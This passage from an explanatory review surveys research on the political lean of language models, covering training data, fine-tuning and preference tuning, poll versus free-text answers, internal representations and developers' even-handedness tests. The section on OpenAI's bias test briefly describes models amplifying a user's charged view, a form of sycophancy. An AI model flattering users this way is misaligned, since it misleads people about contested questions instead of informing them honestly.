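| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

A model that chose each option equally often would have a distance of 0.582. Two of the three tuned models did worse than that, and the third did about the same. When the researchers asked the models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, the differences between groups were about 30% smaller than the real ones in the base models' answers and about twice as large as the real ones in the tuned models' answers.

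The tuned models retained their knowledge of public opinion. When asked to predict the percentages directly, the larger Olmo model had a distance of 0.347 after tuning, compared with 0.460 before. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that tuning narrows a base model's many voices to a single assistant character, which then imitates everyone else, but they leave open which stage of training causes this. Imprinting could explain the loss of variety, but so could any training that rewards one consistent manner.

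*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested a "base" model on 374 Pew questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before the experiment's training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. On questions that divide atheists from Protestants, it was almost even, at 52% to 48%. But the paper uses "base" for whichever model an experiment starts from, which may already have been tuned, so the 82% isn't evidence that pretraining alone produces such a strong lean.

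### Training on a known mix of poll answers

The polls so far can't show what mixture of opinions the models had learned from. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled this mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They chose OpinionQA questions for which the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained three base models on datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Some models received only SFT. Others then received DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

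On reworded versions of the training questions, every combination produced models more one-sided than their data. This held even when the researchers counted the probabilities of all the answers instead of just the most likely one. Models that finished with GRPO exaggerated less than those trained with SFT alone or those that finished with DPO. Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, and their answers then roughly followed the proportions in the data. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less.

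Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can exaggerate a majority, so text-davinci-003's near-unanimity could have come from the example answers used in SFT rather than from preference labels.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean that an earlier round of SFT had created. A second round of SFT on balanced answers removed it, whichever way the model had leaned, while DPO on balanced data left it roughly unchanged. The formula for preference tuning predicts this, since an evenly split pool of raters produces no reward gap, so the starting odds don't change. A developer who recruits a politically balanced pool of raters may therefore still get a model that leans the way its example answers did.

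These leanings also passed between models. The researchers trained smaller models on answers that politically trained Llama models gave to ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems. In every combination they tested, the smaller model moved towards the political side of the Llama model that wrote the answers, even when it came from a different model family. Many developers train on answers from other companies' models, so a leaning in a tuned model may come from raters or example answers that its own developer never used.

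In a separate experiment, Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement between raters by reversing the labels on a random 25% or 45% of questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained reward models on these labels, then used RLHF to tune Llama 3.1 with each reward model. The table shows how often the tuned models chose the majority's side on new questions.

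| Labels favouring the majority's side | β = 5 | β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

At high pressure, a 75% majority had the same effect as a unanimous one. The reward models had learned the majority's general position and applied it to nearly every question, including most of those with reversed labels. A β of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds, because the formula depends on β multiplied by the reward gap, and the gaps in this experiment were mostly well below 0.5. The percentages are approximate because the tuned models often put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answers. The labels also came from a rule instead of people, so the experiment tests the effect of divided labels but not whether raters choose answers based on their opinions.

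### Whether the lean was already in the training text

A model could lean left because the text it learned from leans left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used language models to classify each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

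| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, using many wordings. They grouped the answers into eight issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, and compared them with the positions in the training documents. The average correlation between a model and its data was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as its tuned versions, but less firmly. On law and order, most of the datasets had no clear position, and neither did most of the models.

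This is a good argument that the lean comes from the training text. If it is present before any rater is involved, the raters can't have created it. Tuning might only make it easier to see, as with the base model that often answered at random. In the earlier experiments on reward models, some values also carried over from the base model even when the labels were the same.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests because it rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish cause. The classifiers could also introduce error because they are tuned language models, but they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. A separate count of articles from left- and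 right-leaning news outlets showed a lean in the same direction in the three datasets where the researchers could make one.

Tuning can still shift a model's opinions when the pretraining text already leans one way. OLMo 3's SFT data contains much less political material than its pretraining data, but that material is far more one-sided. A model that reproduced these proportions would take the left-leaning side in about 64% of its political texts after the main stage of pretraining and 86% after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that training on example answers quickly changed a model's stances. The figure for the DPO data is less informative about raters, because it counts left-leaning documents without measuring how the chosen and rejected answers differ in values.

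The training text is therefore a likely source of the lean's direction, and SFT could account for much of the lean's later growth. Neither explains why OpenAI's and AI21's tuned models differed as much as they did, even though their base models resembled the same groups.

### Whether harmlessness and honesty favour the left

Developers usually want their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, regardless of who rates its answers.

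The argument about harmlessness is based on moral psychology research in which liberals put most weight on avoiding harm and on fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines require models to avoid hateful or discriminatory content but don't similarly require them to respect tradition or authority. Honesty adds to the effect because an honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the value of vaccines, views that are more common on the far right.

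If this is correct, even a pool of conservative raters could produce a left-leaning model. A conservative rater asked to choose the less harmful of two answers about immigration might reject one that insults migrants and so choose the answer more favourable to immigration. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in reward models trained only on truthfulness, which supports the argument about honesty.

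The argument works best when one of the answers is false or demeaning. When both are accurate and courteous, as in the rent example, the aims don't favour either side. An honest answer might even help opponents of rent caps by mentioning evidence that caps can discourage building. Even the models trained on truthfulness didn't lean left on every topic. It is therefore too strong to call a left lean inevitable, even if the aims push models to the left on average.

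People also disagree about what counts as harm. On abortion, one rater may see the greater harm in denying a woman the procedure and another in ending the life of a fetus. Both could sincerely follow an instruction to prefer the less harmful answer and still choose opposite answers. If raters interpret "harmful" for themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF, their opinions still affect their labels when they follow the instruction.

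Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health. That evidence might help justify a left-leaning model, but it doesn't explain why a model leans left, because training rewards the answers that a rater or judge model considers less harmful, whatever their actual effects. He also says the lean arises after pretraining, which conflicts with the finding that OLMo 3's base model already had it.

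Having two pools of raters with opposite politics label the same answers would also help here, if both pools received the same instruction to avoid harm. If both sets of labels leaned the same way by the same amount, that would suggest the lean came from the instruction or the answers.

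## Free-text answers and the model's internal representations

Polls may misrepresent chat models by making them choose answers they would not give in conversation. If a user asks whether cities should cap rents, a model might set out the arguments on both sides without choosing one. A poll that offers only "agree" and "disagree" does not allow that reply. Narayanan and Kapoor made an early version of this objection in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). They argued that nobody had a reliable way to elicit a chatbot's opinions, and that a study that discarded unclear answers might have discarded most of what ChatGPT wrote.

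If they are right, a shift in poll answers after tuning doesn't show that users will see the same shift. A balanced style could also hide a lean that a poll would reveal.

### How answers change with the format

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested the objection on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick an option. Without that instruction, no model picked one for more than about three quarters of the propositions, and four of the ten models never did. The researchers read 100 of the replies that picked no option. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides.

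They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about the same propositions, such as in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model changed from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites this tendency to agree as a reason to test models in free text as well. On economic propositions, about two thirds of the changes were from a left-leaning to a right-leaning answer.

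The writing prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment doesn't show what they would have written without that instruction. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues removed the instruction in *IssueBench* (2025). They took requests such as "write a blog about" from real conversations, combined them with 212 political issues, and used another model to classify the stance of each reply.

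Each of the eight models they tested took a single stance, which could be neutral, in most of its replies on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 69 issues and mostly positive or negative on 111, some of which, such as racism, are hardly controversial. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

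On 20 issues, the researchers could compare the replies with opinions that American voters had volunteered on a website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three. They consistently opposed the death penalty, although Democrats were almost evenly divided on it. The forced-choice format therefore can't fully explain the models' left lean, at least for models from 2024, though 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

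The models came from four developers, including Alibaba in China, but differed clearly on very few issues, mainly ones about Chinese politics. If each developer's raters had passed on their own opinions, one might expect more variety. The similarity could still be due to imprinting if the rater pools had similar majority opinions, or if some models were trained on other models' answers. Röttger and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from their results. They suggest, for instance, that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness.

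A model's apparent political lean can also change between two forced-choice tests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested models on a Swiss election questionnaire and then on summaries of 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. Two of the eight models, from xAI and Mistral, voted against 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

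The first test had four answer options and the second only two, which may account for part of the change. Some models may also have known the results of the referendums, which go back to 2021. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of them. A model's lean on abstract questions is still a poor guide to how it will judge a specific law.

### Inside one model before and after tuning

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. As a model reads text, it turns it into long lists of numbers. Tam took the lists that the tuned version produced for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier on them to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The classifier defined a partisan direction, a line through the space of these numbers with Democratic tweets towards one end and Republican tweets towards the other.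 A text's score is its position along this line, and higher scores are more Republican.

Tam then gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured their scores.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

Tuning also changed the model's written answers. The base model took different sides on different subjects, describing abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All as a disaster. The tuned model introduced abortion as a complex topic, listed arguments for and against, and described Medicare for All neutrally. Both versions gave similar advice on cooking a steak.

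Tam concludes that tuning taught the model a norm of neutrality and left the partisan structure in place. On this reading, the tuned model still represents the difference between Republican and Democratic language, but that difference no longer determines what the model writes.

To test this in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find five internal features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some were active in the base model on a few of the 84 openings, but none was active in the tuned model on any of them. Tam then added some of these features while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the tuned model still described them neutrally. However, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did change its political text,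 sometimes towards the opposite side from the one intended.

Tam learned the direction from the tuned model and warns that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship at all, so the fall from 1.753 to about 0.4 does not show that the model lost partisan content. The experiment also cannot fully show that the structure survived tuning, because that would require finding a partisan direction in the base model too.

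Even in the tuned model, a score can reflect style instead of opinion. The model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. About two thirds of that average was a constant that came from the congressional tweets. The feature that contributed most was one for formal text and numbered lists, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

Tuning may have made the model process every request more uniformly, so some of the narrowing may have little to do with politics. Across all the openings, including those about food and shopping, the tuned model used 244 distinct features and the base model used 706.

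The study covers one small model, which Meta tuned without reinforcement learning, using several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and DPO. A model tuned with PPO might change differently. Because the comparison covers all these stages together, it can't show that preference labels taught the model to be balanced. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT on WildChat alone quickly made neutral answers more common.

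In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a larger version of Llama 3.1 moved left on survey questions after tuning. Tam suggests that such results may occur because the questions don't allow a balanced answer. That would explain why a lean appears in survey answers and not in free text, but not why the forced answers lean left.

### Slant that readers perceive

Researchers can also look for slant by asking people to judge a model's ordinary answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on 24 models' answers to questions about 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly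 all the models' answers as left-leaning.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes results from late summer 2025 in which Grok seemed the furthest left of the major models and only Gemini avoided a noticeable left slant. Grok's position is surprising if xAI's tutors followed guidance to look out for "woke ideology". The guidance may have had little effect, or Grok might have leaned even further left without it.

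These judgments measure how answers look to readers, and contested questions have no agreed neutral point to compare the answers with. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in the same models. Adding a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, without any retraining.

The study also provides evidence of self-agreement. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers as higher in quality than Democrats did, and the reverse was true for Democratic-slanted answers. This comes closer to testing imprinting than most of the earlier evidence on raters, because it compares how people with known politics judged AI answers to political questions. However, these people were survey participants, and their ratings were not used to train a model.

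All groups gave their highest quality marks to answers without a slant. A developer who collected preference labels from people like these might therefore get a balanced model even though the raters' own opinions affected the labels. The preference for balance may be smaller than it looks, since people may be more likely to call an answer neutral if they like it.

A single rater pool could produce a model that gives balanced answers in conversation but one-sided answers to poll questions. In the earlier rent-cap example with three answers, raters preferred the answer supporting caps to the one opposing them by 70 to 30, but the balanced answer won the most comparisons overall.

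Suppose the raters compare each pair of answers equally often, and the model is initially equally likely to give any of the three. After Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to the raters' choices and the model is tuned at β = 5, it gives the balanced answer about 80% of the time, supports caps 19% of the time and opposes them less than 1% of the time. If a poll rules out the balanced answer and the other two keep their relative odds, the model will support caps 97% of the time.

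Users would mostly see balanced answers, while a pollster who made the model pick a side would get the same side almost every time. Balanced free text therefore doesn't rule out imprinting, and a strong lean in a forced-choice poll may greatly overstate the lean that users see.

### Tests of even-handedness

Since late 2025, developers have published their own tests of political bias in free text. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

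- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Imprinting should appear even on neutral questions, so the lack of much bias there suggests that it was weak in these models, at least as judged by GPT-5. Amplifying the user's view is closer to sycophancy than to imprinting. Charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones, which could mean that sycophancy was adding to an existing left lean, or just that the liberal questions were more provocative.

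The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of how often its political answers are biased.

Anthropic published its test a month later, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

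A high score doesn't rule out imprinting, because the test mainly measures whether a model helps both sides rather than which view it expresses by default. A model could write equally good essays for and against rent caps on request and still favour caps whenever a user asks what cities should do.

Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, and says that model graders often disagree with the public about slant. Anthropic checked its results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments, while agreement in a similar test with human graders was only 85%. But two models may agree because they miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

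Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley looked for subtler differences. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about both subjects in each of 50 opposing pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique with more caveats.

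They scored how similarly a model framed the two subjects. They scored the helpfulness of its answers separately, because a model that hedges every answer would look perfectly balanced on the first score. They also ran Anthropic's test.

| Model | Similar framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
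| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 looks almost even-handed on one test and quite uneven on another, so a claim that a model is politically neutral means little unless it names the test. The framing score also doesn't show which side a model favoured. Where the direction is clear, as with the two religions, the cause could be training to avoid insulting minorities rather than the raters' politics. The subjects in a pair may also deserve different treatment, and a model, GPT-5.5, judged the answers.

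Unequal treatment can have causes other than opinion. In *Polistemics* (2026), models treated German parties largely equally under normal conditions, but the gaps between parties grew when the available information was incomplete or contradictory. When the relevant information was missing, a Qwen model scored 28 percentage points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others.

### Where a norm of balance could come from

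Raters might teach a model to be balanced because they prefer balanced answers, as the participants in the perceived-slant study did. The norm of balance would then reflect the raters' shared taste. Raters might also reward balance because the developer told them to, and their labels would then pass on the developer's view of how a model should discuss politics.

A developer can also teach the norm without raters. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Phan and colleagues needed no human labels for the consistency training in the table. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro reward helpful, balanced answers to about 1,000 prompts. Gemini also wrote the left- and right-leaning examples that defined the midpoint, so any slant in those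 examples would shift what the trained model treats as balanced.

None of these studies varied the raters or their instructions, so they can't show which source made today's models balanced. An experiment could have two groups of raters with the same mix of opinions compare answers that support caps, oppose them or balance the two positions. One group would choose freely, and the other would be instructed to reward balance. If only the second group's labels produced a balanced model, the norm would have come from the instruction. Testing both models in free text and in a forced-choice poll would also show whether the instruction had removed the raters' lean or only made it harder to see.
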